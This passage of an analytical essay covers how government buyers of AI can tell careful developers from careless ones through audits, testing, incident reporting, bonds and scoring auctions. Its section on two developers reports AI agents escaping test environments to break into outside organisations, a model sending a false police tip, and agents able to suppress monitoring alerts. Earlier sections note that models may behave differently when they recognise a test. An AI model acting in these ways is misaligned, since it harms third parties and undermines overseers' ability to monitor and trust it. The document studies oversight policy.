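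In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already provide limited assurance and might provide moderate assurance within months. They thought the two higher levels needed new technology. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and they considered this review one of the first examples of limited assurance.

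The careless developer in the earlier model deliberately fakes its records, which a limited audit can't detect. A clause that requires only limited assurance might expose a disorganised firm but would do little to deter one that forges records well. To screen developers with an audit clause, an agency would want at least moderate assurance. That would cost about $1 million, which is a tenth of what a contract leaves the developer in the basic model but far more than a city could pay to check a $50,000 tool. Buyers could share these audits, because they examine the developer and not just one customer's product. Twenty agencies sharing one audit would pay $50,000 each.

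Brundage and colleagues also see audits as a remedy for adverse selection, because buyers could tell responsible developers from rivals that make similar claims while spending less. But if audits stay voluntary and buyers ignore the results, responsible developers pay for the audit on top of their safety work and fall further behind those rivals.

The audit fee doesn't separate careful developers from careless ones, because both pay roughly the same. The risk of a bad finding does, but the proposal weakens this effect by letting a company fix problems before the auditor publishes. Although this is good for safety, a developer with forty faults and one with two could end up with the same clean report. An agency that wants to select careful developers should ask for the auditor's original list of faults.

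Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, and these organisations would gain business if governments required audits. The proposal nonetheless openly describes the limits of the cheaper audits, the ones its contributors could sell today.

### Can the government do the testing?

A government with its own testers would not have to worry about auditors who want repeat business. In the United States, the main civilian body for testing advanced models is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

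OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tillipman's *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026). CAISI is also linked to federal purchasing through a March 2026 agreement to support evaluations for USAi, the GSA platform through which federal agencies test and adopt AI.

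An executive order in early June then gave a different agency the most important decision. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A week later, Tillipman notes, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect, though its internal testing continued.

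The centre had still not resumed publication by 8 November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an Associated Press account. The head of NIST was running the centre temporarily, and two former officials said its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Some work connected with the centre still reaches the public. In October, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

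The June order also called for a voluntary testing framework. On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose its text, measures or start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It had still not released the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

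The centre is therefore less useful to a buyer than its record of 40 assessments suggests. The five developers with agreements include most of the leading American ones, so taking part does not distinguish among them. The assessment results might, but only for buyers who can see them. Federal agencies may learn something through USAi, while a city or state presumably learns nothing. Tillipman expects agencies to treat participation as a credential anyway, because most can't assess an advanced model themselves. She also warns against treating the "covered" label as an endorsement. The label means that a model is powerful enough to need special handling, so a careless developer could earn it too.

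The centre is also limited by its budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, this would pay for about ten moderate-assurance audits and nothing else. The centre's agreements concentrate on national security, so a benefits agency that wants to know whether a claim reader flags foreign surnames too often will have to test that itself.

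### Passing the test without being careful

Even an honest and skilled tester can be misled if the developer knows the questions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new arithmetic problems to match GSM8k, a widely used public set. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both. A buyer who relied on the public scores would have given some developers credit for memorisation, intended or not.

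A developer can also give testers a different product from the one its customers get. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which researchers discovered by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public chatbot ranking, where it came second. The version Meta released to the public later came 32nd. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, so this was not a fraud like Volkswagen's, but anyone who chose the model for its rank would have received a different version. AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, even if nobody at the company wants them to.

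Some audits are accurate but too narrow. Brundage and colleagues describe how an auditor can clear a company's best-known product without examining a riskier version built for one customer. A developer might also pass with one set of filters and then relax them, or give the model access to new tools, without altering the model. Parts that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. The audit report can be true in all these cases, which makes it hard for a buyer to hold the developer to account.

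New York City's law on hiring software shows how much scope matters. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish a yearly bias audit. The audit compares how the tool treats applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, but need not check whether it disadvantages disabled people or picks good workers. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. When researchers checked 391 employers in 2024, they found only 18 audit reports. They couldn't tell which of the others were breaking the law and which had decided it didn't apply to them.

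The city department that enforces the law reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and reported 17 potential cases in December 2025. If all 17 were real, the city's detection rate was about 6%. In the earlier model, a rate that low would deter a faker only if the penalty were very large.

Buyers may also never use the audit rights they have. If they audit one contract in twenty, even a perfect audit catches only 5% of the developers that only look careful. In 2011, the Pentagon's own contract audit agency had a backlog of about 25,000 cost claims from contractors, some many years old. If developers expect similar delays, they will have little reason to refuse an audit clause, and careful and careless ones will all sign it.

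### Why effort goes to what the buyer measures

In Burnat and Davidson's model, the vendor is only as open as the buyer requires and does less to prevent harm than would be best for society. They call this "proxy compliance", and it happens without lying or forgery. A buyer that can't easily leave hardly monitors its vendor, so the vendor expects fewer penalties and spends less on prevention.

As the buyer becomes more dependent, the vendor's openness to audit stays at the required minimum while its system becomes more harmful, so the buyer gets no warning from the paperwork. Researchers could test this by comparing vendors' documents with their incident rates before and after customers become locked in, though Burnat and Davidson have so far used only invented numbers.

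Minimum requirements can still reduce harm. In the earlier example, a locked-in buyer faced a 37% chance of harm when the required openness was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the requirement to 0.5 in the same equations lowers the chance to 19%, because a more open system gives enforcers more evidence. But the requirement has to concern real access, because a longer form would raise the vendor's costs without making harm easier to detect.

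Independent audits are the most effective remedy in the model if they are strong enough. To eliminate harm in the example, they must add 0.42 to the vendor's exposure to penalties, more than twice the 0.18 from the minimum openness alone. An auditor who depends on the vendor adds little, as we would expect from the false readings in Gujarat.

The model treats all vendors alike, but its equations suggest a way to tell them apart. The extra penalties a vendor risks by opening its system further are proportional to the chance that the system causes harm. A vendor whose system has a 5% chance of causing harm risks an eighth as much as one with a 40% chance, if the buyer inspects both equally closely. Giving access to the working system may therefore burden vendors of riskier systems more than vendors of safer ones, a difference that is shrinking for documents.

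### What tougher tests cost an honest supplier

The obvious way to deal with developers that train for the test is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that will grade models on data exclusive to it (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Tillipman agrees that developers would game a published set of questions almost immediately, but objects to also keeping the standard secret. Brundage and colleagues would have companies promise not to look at the questions or train on them. Auditors could also plant distinctive data among the questions to check later whether a model had learned from them.

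An honest developer has reason to dislike a test it can't see, because the test may be wrong. Suppose the agency tests each claim reader on 200 genuine claims and fails any that wrongly flags more than 5% of them. A careless developer whose true rate is 8% will fail 93% of the time, but a careful one whose true rate is 4% will fail 18% of the time, through bad luck in the choice of claims. With 2,000 claims, the careful developer fails only about 1% of the time and the careless one almost always. In the basic model, using the larger test would raise the largest penalty a careful developer would accept from about 340 to more than 6,000. The agency could also let a developer that fails see the questions it got wrong and challenge them, then replace those questions before the next round.

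To catch a developer that shows inspectors a special version, the agency can test the system its staff actually use. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical "signatures" of the audited model and the deployed one. They also note that special treatment for the auditor can spoil some tests, such as those that check whether a company notices misuse of its service. For these, the auditor should use an ordinary account. Such checks place little burden on honest suppliers, though the agency must keep its test claims separate from real people's cases. The checks do not cover the developer's other products.

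Continuous access is harder on honest suppliers. Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to lapse when the system changes materially, but they accept that there is no agreed definition of a material change. If every update triggers a $20,000 review, a developer that fixes faults monthly pays $240,000 a year, while one that ignores them and updates once pays $20,000. Developers would then pay more for correcting faults, which is part of behaving well under scrutiny. As a remedy, they propose matching each check to how fast its subject changes, using automatic monitoring for the system's everyday behaviour, a special review after a major release or a serious incident, and a yearly or half-yearly review of how the company is run.

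Some careful developers will still refuse deep access to protect their trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors count a refusal against a company only if the company lacks an adequate justification, and they call for a fair way to settle disputes. The on-site inspections they suggest would make a refusal harder to justify.

An agency could compensate suppliers for the disruption of an audit, but only if they pass. Suppose an audit costs a developer 10 in staff time and catches half of all fakers. If the auditor never wrongly accuses careful developers, they would always get the 10 back, while fakers would recover 5 on average. The refund would encourage careful developers to bid, and it would add 5 to the cost gap between them and fakers.

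## Do duties to report and cooperate reward honest developers or punish them?

A developer usually learns of a failure before its customer does. If an update makes the benefits agency's claim reader reject genuine claims from one district, the developer may see the problem in its error logs weeks before the agency learns of it from an auditor or from a large number of complaints. The agency wants to know immediately, but a developer that reports the failure may be giving the agency evidence to penalize it.

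### When reporting pays

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a rule-breaker will report itself if the penalty after reporting is lower than the penalty after discovery multiplied by the chance of discovery. Suppose a contract charges $100,000 for a failure that outsiders discover, and they discover 30% of the failures a developer doesn't report. Silence then costs the developer $30,000 per failure on average, so it will report if the charge for a reported failure is lower than that. If that charge is $29,000, the developer will tell the agency about every failure it knows of, and it will have almost as much reason to prevent failures as it would without the lower charge for reporting.

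Publicity makes this condition harder to meet. If bad press costs the developer $20,000 whether it reports the failure or someone else discovers it, the expected cost of silence is 30% of $120,000, or $36,000. Reporting costs the charge plus $20,000, so the charge must now be below $16,000 for reporting to cost less. The agency sets its own charge, but it can't control what newspapers, rivals or prosecutors do with the report.

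### Why counting reports ranks developers backwards

A developer can report only the failures it finds. Suppose a careful developer has 10 incidents in a year and detects 90% of them, so it reports 9. A careless one has 20, detects 10% and reports 2. An official who counts reports will conclude that the careless developer is more than four times as safe, although it had twice as many incidents and missed 18 of them.

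The official can correct this by using incidents that the agency's testers, claimants' lawyers or other outsiders find. The table gives averages and assumes that outsiders find 30% of each developer's incidents, whether or not the developer also found them.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Reported by the developer | 9 | 2 |
| Found by outsiders | 3 | 6 |
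| Found by outsiders and also reported | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Share of outsiders' finds also reported | 90% | 10% |

The last row shows each developer's inferred detection rate, which the agency could not observe. Dividing the number of reports by that rate gives the true number of incidents, which is 9 / 0.9 = 10 for one developer and 2 / 0.1 = 20 for the other. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next.

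The method works with few incidents when developers differ this much. The careful developer would have reported at least two of the three incidents outsiders found 97% of the time, while the careless one would have reported at least three of the six they found less than 2% of the time. Real developers probably differ less. Everyone also finds conspicuous failures more easily, which makes a developer's detection rate look better than it is.

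A simpler measure is the share of all known incidents that only outsiders found, which is 3% for the careful developer and 73% for the careless one. But a developer can lower its share by reporting trivial glitches. If the careless one also reports 50 of them, its share falls to 9%. The agency should therefore count only serious incidents, or measure the proportion of outsiders' finds that the developer had reported, which extra reports of trivial glitches don't change.

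Under the GSA clause's seven-day notice requirement, a developer that takes two months to notice weakened safeguards and a day to report them is on time. An agency that wants to reward monitoring should measure reporting speed from the day the failure began. It can judge whether the first report was complete by comparing it with what emerged later, and whether the problem was fixed by running the claims that failed through the system again.

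Penalties can also charge a careful developer more than a careless one. If the contract charges $100,000 for every known incident, whoever finds it, an honest, careful developer pays $900,000 for the nine incidents it reports and an average of $30,000 for the one it missed. The careless developer pays $200,000 for its two reports and an average of $540,000 for the 18 incidents it missed, which is $190,000 less in total. If the charge for reported incidents is cut to $25,000, the careful developer owes $255,000 and the careless one owes $590,000.

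Even then, the developer may have little reason to look for incidents. Finding and reporting one saves it only $5,000 compared with leaving it undetected, or $45,000 a year for nine incidents, which may not cover the cost of monitoring. If the agency doubles the charge for incidents that outsiders find first, the annual saving rises to $315,000. The doubled charge has to apply whether or not the developer knew of the incident, because a penalty only for proven concealment would not apply to a developer that never looks. As with any heavier penalty, mistaken findings would then cost careful developers more.

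### Polluters that turned themselves in

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy has reduced or waived penalties for a company that finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days. The company must also find and disclose the violation before a regulator or somebody else would probably have found it. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

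Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether reporting one's own violations predicts better conduct. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with facilities that had not. Each match was in the same industry and had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. Toffel and Short counted accidental and other one-time releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer of these releases than their matches would predict.

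Nearly all the improvement came from facilities with clean recent records, whose releases fell by 23%. Releases from facilities with recent violations fell by 7%, which could be chance. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, so it is only suggestive. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude more generally that firms that disclosed and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance.

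A new plant manager might both disclose old violations and repair the tanks, and matching on past records can't rule that out. The result is still encouraging for a buyer, because disclosure helped predict what a facility would do next. Facilities also kept the regulator's goodwill after disclosing. Some officials told Toffel and Short that they regarded disclosures as a warning sign, but inspections of facilities that disclosed fell by 17%, and by 23% for those with clean records.

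The scheme's main weakness is that companies disclosed mostly minor violations, which involved paperwork more often than those found by inspectors did. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm, so it gives companies no incentive to report the cases that matter most. A benefits agency that copied the policy might hear about late documents but not about wrongly rejected claimants.

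Toffel and Short also point out that admitting a violation is a believable signal partly because it is risky, and that it loses this value when regulators make self-policing programmes low-risk to join. An agency that waives every penalty will therefore receive more reports but learn less about a developer from the fact that it reported.

### What American contractors must disclose

The Pentagon began inviting contractors to report their own wrongdoing in 1986, but few did. Since 2008, the Federal Acquisition Regulation has required federal contractors to do so on larger contracts. A contractor with credible evidence of certain crimes connected with the contract, such as fraud or bribery, or of a violation of the civil False Claims Act, must tell the agency's inspector general in writing. The government can debar a firm whose managers knowingly fail to disclose such evidence.

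The False Claims Act punishes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money, and "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. An honest failure isn't a false claim, so a developer doesn't break this law just because its software for reading claims rejects genuine claimants. But a developer may well break it by billing the agency while knowing that the test records it promised are invented.

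The Act sets damages at three times the government's loss but lets a court reduce them to double if the firm discloses within 30 days, before any action has begun, and cooperates fully. On a loss of $1 million, a firm would pay $2 million if it confessed and $3 million if it was caught. Under Kaplow and Shavell's condition, it would confess only if its chance of being caught was above two-thirds. The threat of debarment lowers that threshold. If being caught would also lead to an exclusion costing the firm $10 million, and confessing would prevent the exclusion, the firm would do better to confess once its chance of being caught was above 15%.

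Since 2021 the Justice Department has used the Act against contractors that misstate their cybersecurity. Verizon's business arm reported its own shortfalls, investigated them and settled in 2023 for $4.1 million, about 1.5 times the amount counted as restitution. Firms that don't report themselves often settle for about double the restitution, so the discount on its own is small. Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 after its former head of cybersecurity sued on the government's behalf, and he received $2.6 million of it. A whistleblower also started the case against MORSECORP, the contractor that overstated its security score.

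These cases show that false statements can be expensive when an insider comes forward. But to set its penalties, an agency would need to know how many contractors lie and go unpunished, which these cases can't show.

### Two AI developers under scrutiny

In July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. This counts against OpenAI's monitoring. It also makes its 21 July announcement weak evidence of honesty, because Hugging Face already knew. OpenAI's later conduct is more informative. It published technical reports, and the evaluator METR investigated the incident.

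The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* (2026). *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and disclosed three intrusions into other organisations' systems. One developer's disclosure thus led a rival to discover failures it had missed, a benefit that no penalty formula for a single supplier takes into account.

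In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only these three incidents. A wider search found a fourth, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes. Anthropic also released one transcript for outsiders to analyse. A purchaser could fairly mark the first report down for being incomplete and the second up for correcting it.

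On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on real websites, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and the police learned of it from the company 81 days later, on 7 October, going by the dates in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

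A purchaser should ask when Anthropic noticed the submission, because a long delay before then would suggest weak monitoring and a long delay afterwards would suggest reluctance to report it. Telling the police, who had known nothing until Anthropic contacted them, is a better sign of honesty than admitting something to a victim that already knows. But by October Congress was also asking the company questions, so Anthropic may have thought discovery was more likely than in July.

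Anthropic has also corrected an earlier assessment after finding a gap in the safeguards on platforms used by its contractors. It raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low" and said similar unknown problems were now more likely, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A buyer comparing ratings would rank Anthropic below a developer that kept a "very low" rating because it never rechecked.

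OpenAI's disclosures have had harsher consequences. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control over agents to investigators, but only 27 to the public. No court has tested the allegation, and some of the unpublished incidents may be trivial, but a purchaser that relied on the public list would have wanted to know about the full number.

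The lawsuit could make other developers more or less willing to disclose, depending on which part of it they notice. A developer that looks at the gap between 80 and 27 will see a reason to publish everything. But the Attorney General also cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from this that it should not publish the next such report. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major developer has identified.

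The fixed penalties are unlikely to determine whether these duties reward or punish honest developers. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which comes to $400,000 if a court counts each of 80 incidents once. A different way of counting could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost far more.

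A purchaser can't tell from any of this which company is more careful, because the totals depend on how hard each one searched and what it counted as an incident. A developer that has disclosed nothing may never have searched. An agency could ask every bidder to run the same search over the same period, using the same definition of an incident. It should also ask who found each incident first.

### Could a warning help a rival?

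Besides avoiding blame, developers have a competitive reason to stay silent, because evidence that a model is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn defenders about a hazard, such as a model that finds flaws in widely used software. A rival sees the warning, infers that the laboratory may have made progress, and decides whether to speed up its own research. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often.

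In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of a hazard issue a warning, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. A larger reward for reporting raises these rates to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up every time, and accidents become more likely than if nobody could issue warnings. A small reward does better than none, and warnings that laboratories give without outside reward always reduce the risk in this model.

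Accident risk falls more than six times as much when laboratories in the example can also report privately to a smaller group of defenders for the same outside reward. Nearly a third of both kinds of laboratory then report, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings.

Ding chose these numbers for illustration, and the model assumes a single rival whose haste endangers everybody. Ding's model has little bearing on a claim reader, because competitors would learn almost nothing about frontier research from its faults. For agencies that buy the most advanced AI models, though, it is a good argument for giving confidential reports the same credit as published ones. The agency would then need somebody with access to the developer's records to check that the confidential reports are complete. Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator could hold confidential logs of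 mandatory evaluations for comparison with the public warnings.

### Safe harbours, whistleblowers and concealment

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish specified conduct. An agency could promise that a failure reported promptly and fixed on time will not lower the developer's rating or lead to the loss of the contract. It would be better not to copy the Audit Policy's exclusion for serious harm. Claimants who lost benefits should still be able to seek compensation, and they can if the agency waives only its own penalty.

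Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for a different group, the researchers and auditors who look for faults in good faith. They would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and they warn against leaving a gap in liability. Such protection makes silence riskier for developers. If outsiders found 50% of unreported failures instead of 30%, silence would cost $50,000 in the earlier example, and a developer would report even if reporting carried a $40,000 charge.

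Protecting employees who report problems has a similar effect and places little burden on a careful developer, since its staff have less to reveal. Federal law already forbids contractors to retaliate against employees who report a violation of law related to a contract or a substantial danger to public health or safety. California passed a law in 2025 protecting staff who assess catastrophic risks at the largest AI developers. An agency can add a term that names a contact for the developer's engineers and bars any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting. Some complaints will be mistaken or malicious, so the agency should treat a complaint as a reason to inspect rather than as proof.

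Whistleblowers can expose only what somebody inside the company knows. If a developer doesn't monitor its system, engineers have no damaging logs to leak, and only outside tests will reveal the system's failures. Penalties for concealment have the same weakness, because the agency must prove that the developer knew of a failure. The best proof is usually a dated internal log, so these penalties are easiest to enforce against firms that keep good logs. The contract can remove the advantage of not keeping logs by requiring a dated incident log and, where the developer has kept none, treating it as having known of a failure from the day the failure began.

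## Would a choice of contracts, a bond or a track record tell the buyer more?

A standard clause lets developers only sign or stay away, whereas Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurer gave drivers a choice of policies. Offering a choice is screening in the strict sense, and a buyer of AI can do it too. The benefits agency could offer an audited contract for its claim reader and a smaller contract, without a deep audit, for work in which mistakes do little harm, such as drafting the staff newsletter. A developer that picks the smaller contract reveals something about itself and still has a reason to bid.

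### What a second, smaller contract changes

In the basic model, the audit catches half of all fakes and the penalty is 100. Complying costs a careful developer 20, while a careless one can upgrade for 120 or fake compliance for 5. Suppose any developer would make 40 from the small contract. A careless developer will now try for the audited contract only if it expects to make more than 40 from it.

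| Value of the audited contract | Careless developer, audited contract only | Careless developer, both on offer | Careful developer, both on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Stays out | Takes the small one | Takes the small one |
| 100 | Stays out | Takes the small one | Takes the audited one |
| 120 | Signs and fakes | Takes the small one | Takes the audited one |
| 140 | Signs and upgrades | Takes the small one | Takes the audited one |
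| 180 | Signs and upgrades | Signs and upgrades | Takes the audited one |

Careless developers now avoid the audited contract until it is worth 160, compared with 110 when it was the only contract on offer. Nobody fakes any more, because faking beats upgrading only on contracts worth less than 130, where it earns less than 10.

Careful developers, however, now need an audited contract worth at least 60, up from 20, because they could take the newsletter too. The choice separates the two types when the audited contract is worth between 60 and 160. If the small contract were worth 80, that range would move up to between 100 and 200 without widening. The choice also can't make up for a poor audit. If the audit caught only 20% of fakes, the range would run from 60 to about 81.

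A drawback is that the agency knowingly deals with careless developers. This is tolerable only while the work stays harmless, which it would not if staff started using a newsletter tool for letters to claimants. The contract should rule out other uses and give its holder no advantage in later bidding. The agency also needs enough small jobs for the developers that choose them. If a developer that chooses one has only a one-in-four chance of getting it, the choice is worth 10, and careless developers will switch to an audited contract once that contract is worth more than 130.

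Offering a choice of contracts has other drawbacks that are easier to miss. When the audited contract is worth 140, a careless developer that would have built proper testing to win it now takes the small newsletter contract and stays careless. A careful but secretive developer, for which disclosure adds 90 to the usual cost of 20, would earn 30 from the audited contract and 40 from the small one, so the agency loses it for the more important job.

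Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed the theory of such menus in the 1980s, for governments that can't see what a supplier's work costs. In a simple version, the government offers either a fixed price of 100 or repayment of actual costs plus 5. A firm that can do the job for 80 takes the fixed price and keeps 20. A firm whose costs would be 110 takes the repayment, since it would lose 10 on the fixed price. The government learns which firm is efficient, but pays that firm 20 more than the job costs. Economists call this extra an information rent, and the buyer can reduce it by making the other contract less attractive. The agency should likewise keep the value of its small contract low. If the audited contract is worth 130, anything slightly above 10 is enough.

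### Points for openness

A scoring auction lets bidders choose how much quality to offer. The agency announces in advance how much weight it will give each kind of quality relative to price, and the bidder with the best total score wins.

Suppose two developers can each build the basic system for 100, and the agency values access to the raw test logs at 30. Providing access costs the careful developer 5 and the careless one 28, since the careless one has no logs yet. If the agency credits access at the full 30 when it scores bids, the careless developer can offer the system with access for 128, so the careful one wins at just under that price and makes about 23. If the agency credits access at only 20, the careless developer does better to leave it out and bid 100. The careful one can then charge at most 120, so the agency pays about 8 less for the same system and logs.

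Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, proves that, in general, a buyer that can commit to a scoring rule does best to credit quality at less than its true value. Without that commitment, bidders supply more quality than the buyer would like to pay for. But an agency that sets the credit too low may get no access at all. Here nobody offers any if the credit is below 5, and the agency doesn't know that threshold in advance. A low credit can also lead the agency to reject the better supplier. If the careful developer's basic costs were 118 instead of 100, it would win with a credit of 30 but lose with a credit of 20, even though the agency would be better off choosing it.

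Scoring bids usually works better than setting a minimum quality and choosing on price. Asker and Cantillon (2008) show this in *Properties of scoring auctions*, and also show that scoring beats "beauty contests", in which the buyer doesn't say how it will weigh the bids. In *Procurement when Price and Quality Matter*, Asker and Cantillon (2010) find that it also beats bargaining and often comes close to the best result any method could achieve. Their model assumes that the buyer can write quality into the contract and enforce it, which is much more realistic for log access or a reporting deadline than for how careful a developer is. A careless developer could promise access to win points and then stall, so the agency should give points mainly for what bidders can hand over before the award.

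### Staking money on a clean inspection

A developer that posts a bond deposits money that it forfeits if the auditor finds its records false, so posting one shows some confidence in those records. The agency doesn't have to sue for a penalty, and the developer can't avoid paying by running out of money. If the audit catches half of the developers that fake their records and wrongly faults one careful developer in ten, a bond of 100 costs a faker 50 on average and a careful developer 10.

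But a bond also ties up money, which costs poorer firms more. Over a three-year contract, a large firm that borrows at 5% a year pays 15 to finance the bond, while a start-up that borrows at 20% pays 60. The bond then costs a careful start-up 70 in total and a rich faker 65. If the agency lets bidders choose the size of their bonds and gives points for bigger ones, it will partly be scoring wealth. Scoring each bond relative to the firm's revenue would remove some of the richer firms' advantage.

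A warranty depends on results instead of records. Suppose the developer owes $500 for every genuine claim its system wrongly flags. On 10,000 genuine claims, a careful developer with an error rate of 4% would pay $200,000, and a careless one with a rate of 8% would pay $400,000. Neither has to open its files, so a careful developer that is secretive could still accept the warranty. But the warranty pays only for errors that somebody discovers. If claimants contest a quarter of the wrong decisions, the difference between the two developers shrinks from $200,000 to $50,000.

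The pledges to pay damages in Bauer's model work similarly, within a range of contract values. In one example, scaled so that clients pay 100 extra for a firm they believe is competent, the pledge costs the competent firm about 51 and the incompetent one about 117, so only the competent firm gains by pledging. Even so, both firms may decline to pledge. If nobody pledges and clients treat every firm as average, each earns 50, while a competent firm that pledged would earn only 17 if clients mistook it for an incompetent one.

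An insurer that never inspects the firm can't widen that range. If it takes on nine-tenths of the risk, the firm can pledge ten times as much, but each dollar pledged creates only a tenth as much difference in cost between competent and incompetent firms, so the two effects cancel out. When the insurer charges a whole profession one premium, more insurance only moves the range towards larger contracts, as a bigger newsletter contract did. In Bauer's illustrative figures, increasing the insurer's capital from 1.8 to 100 raises the largest contract in the range from about 2 to about 53.

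In Bauer's model, competent firms lose from the single premium because they subsidise the others. They keep 49% of the gain from pledging if the insurer never inspects and 97% if it inspects fully. The pledge adds less as more of the insurer's findings reach clients, so an agency might do better to ask for the underwriter's inspection report than for a bigger policy.

The buyer should also read the bidder's insurance policy, because a general certificate of insurance may not mean that the product is covered. According to Bauer, insurers began adding exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies in January 2026, although policies written specifically for AI, with limits in the tens of millions, had also started to appear.

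### What happened when a Roman utility started keeping score

Established developers can offer their past conduct as evidence. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, studied 230 projects by 125 Indian firms that wrote customised software. The firms' contracts, and the outcomes of renegotiating them, varied with characteristics that plausibly reflect reputation. Younger firms, for instance, more often worked for a fixed price and so carried more of the cost when a project overran. Clients evidently relied on reputation, but this is weaker evidence that a track record is informative than a finding that reputable firms did better work would be.

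Acea, a utility in Rome, provides a more direct test. It hires contractors to maintain its electricity grid, and after several deadly accidents it decided in 2007 to rate their work. Its engineers inspected randomly chosen sites and checked up to 136 items, such as safety gear, materials and paperwork. Two months later, Acea told the contractors that future auctions would weight the ratings at 25% and price at 75%. Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, who had helped design part of the scheme, followed the results for ten years (*Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, 2023).

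Compliance rose from 25% before the announcement to over 80% by the time Acea held the first scored auction in May 2010, then settled at about 90%. The formula gave contractors a large incentive to comply, since one rated 90 could bid higher than one rated 25 by about 22% of the maximum price and still tie. Compliance rose most on the items that carried the most weight, which suggests that contractors were responding to the score and not just to being inspected. Andreyanov and colleagues had no comparison group for compliance, but Acea's blackouts fell relative to those at other utilities, while leaks in its water network, which the scheme did not cover, showed no such fall.

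The prices Acea paid contractors did not rise significantly overall. Contractors cut their prices at first, probably because only those with current work could earn a rating.

The scheme was much better at changing conduct than at selecting contractors, and practically all of the contractors improved. After the announcement, 36 bidders dropped out and only three new ones appeared, but the departures were gradual, and the firms that left had earlier bid much like the ones that stayed. In the 34 scored auctions that the researchers analysed in detail, every bidder had a rating above 76, so the rating could be worth at most about 8% of the maximum price. A buyer could no longer have told from those ratings which contractors had been careless in 2007.

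Acea dropped the scoring after about a year, when it had new managers and faced opposition from bidders and doubts about the scoring's legality. It kept the inspections and let inspectors stop work until a contractor fixed serious violations, and compliance stayed high. Such a system suits only buyers that hold many auctions for similar contracts, Andreyanov and colleagues caution, and few agencies buy claim readers that often.

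### Ratings that nobody fails

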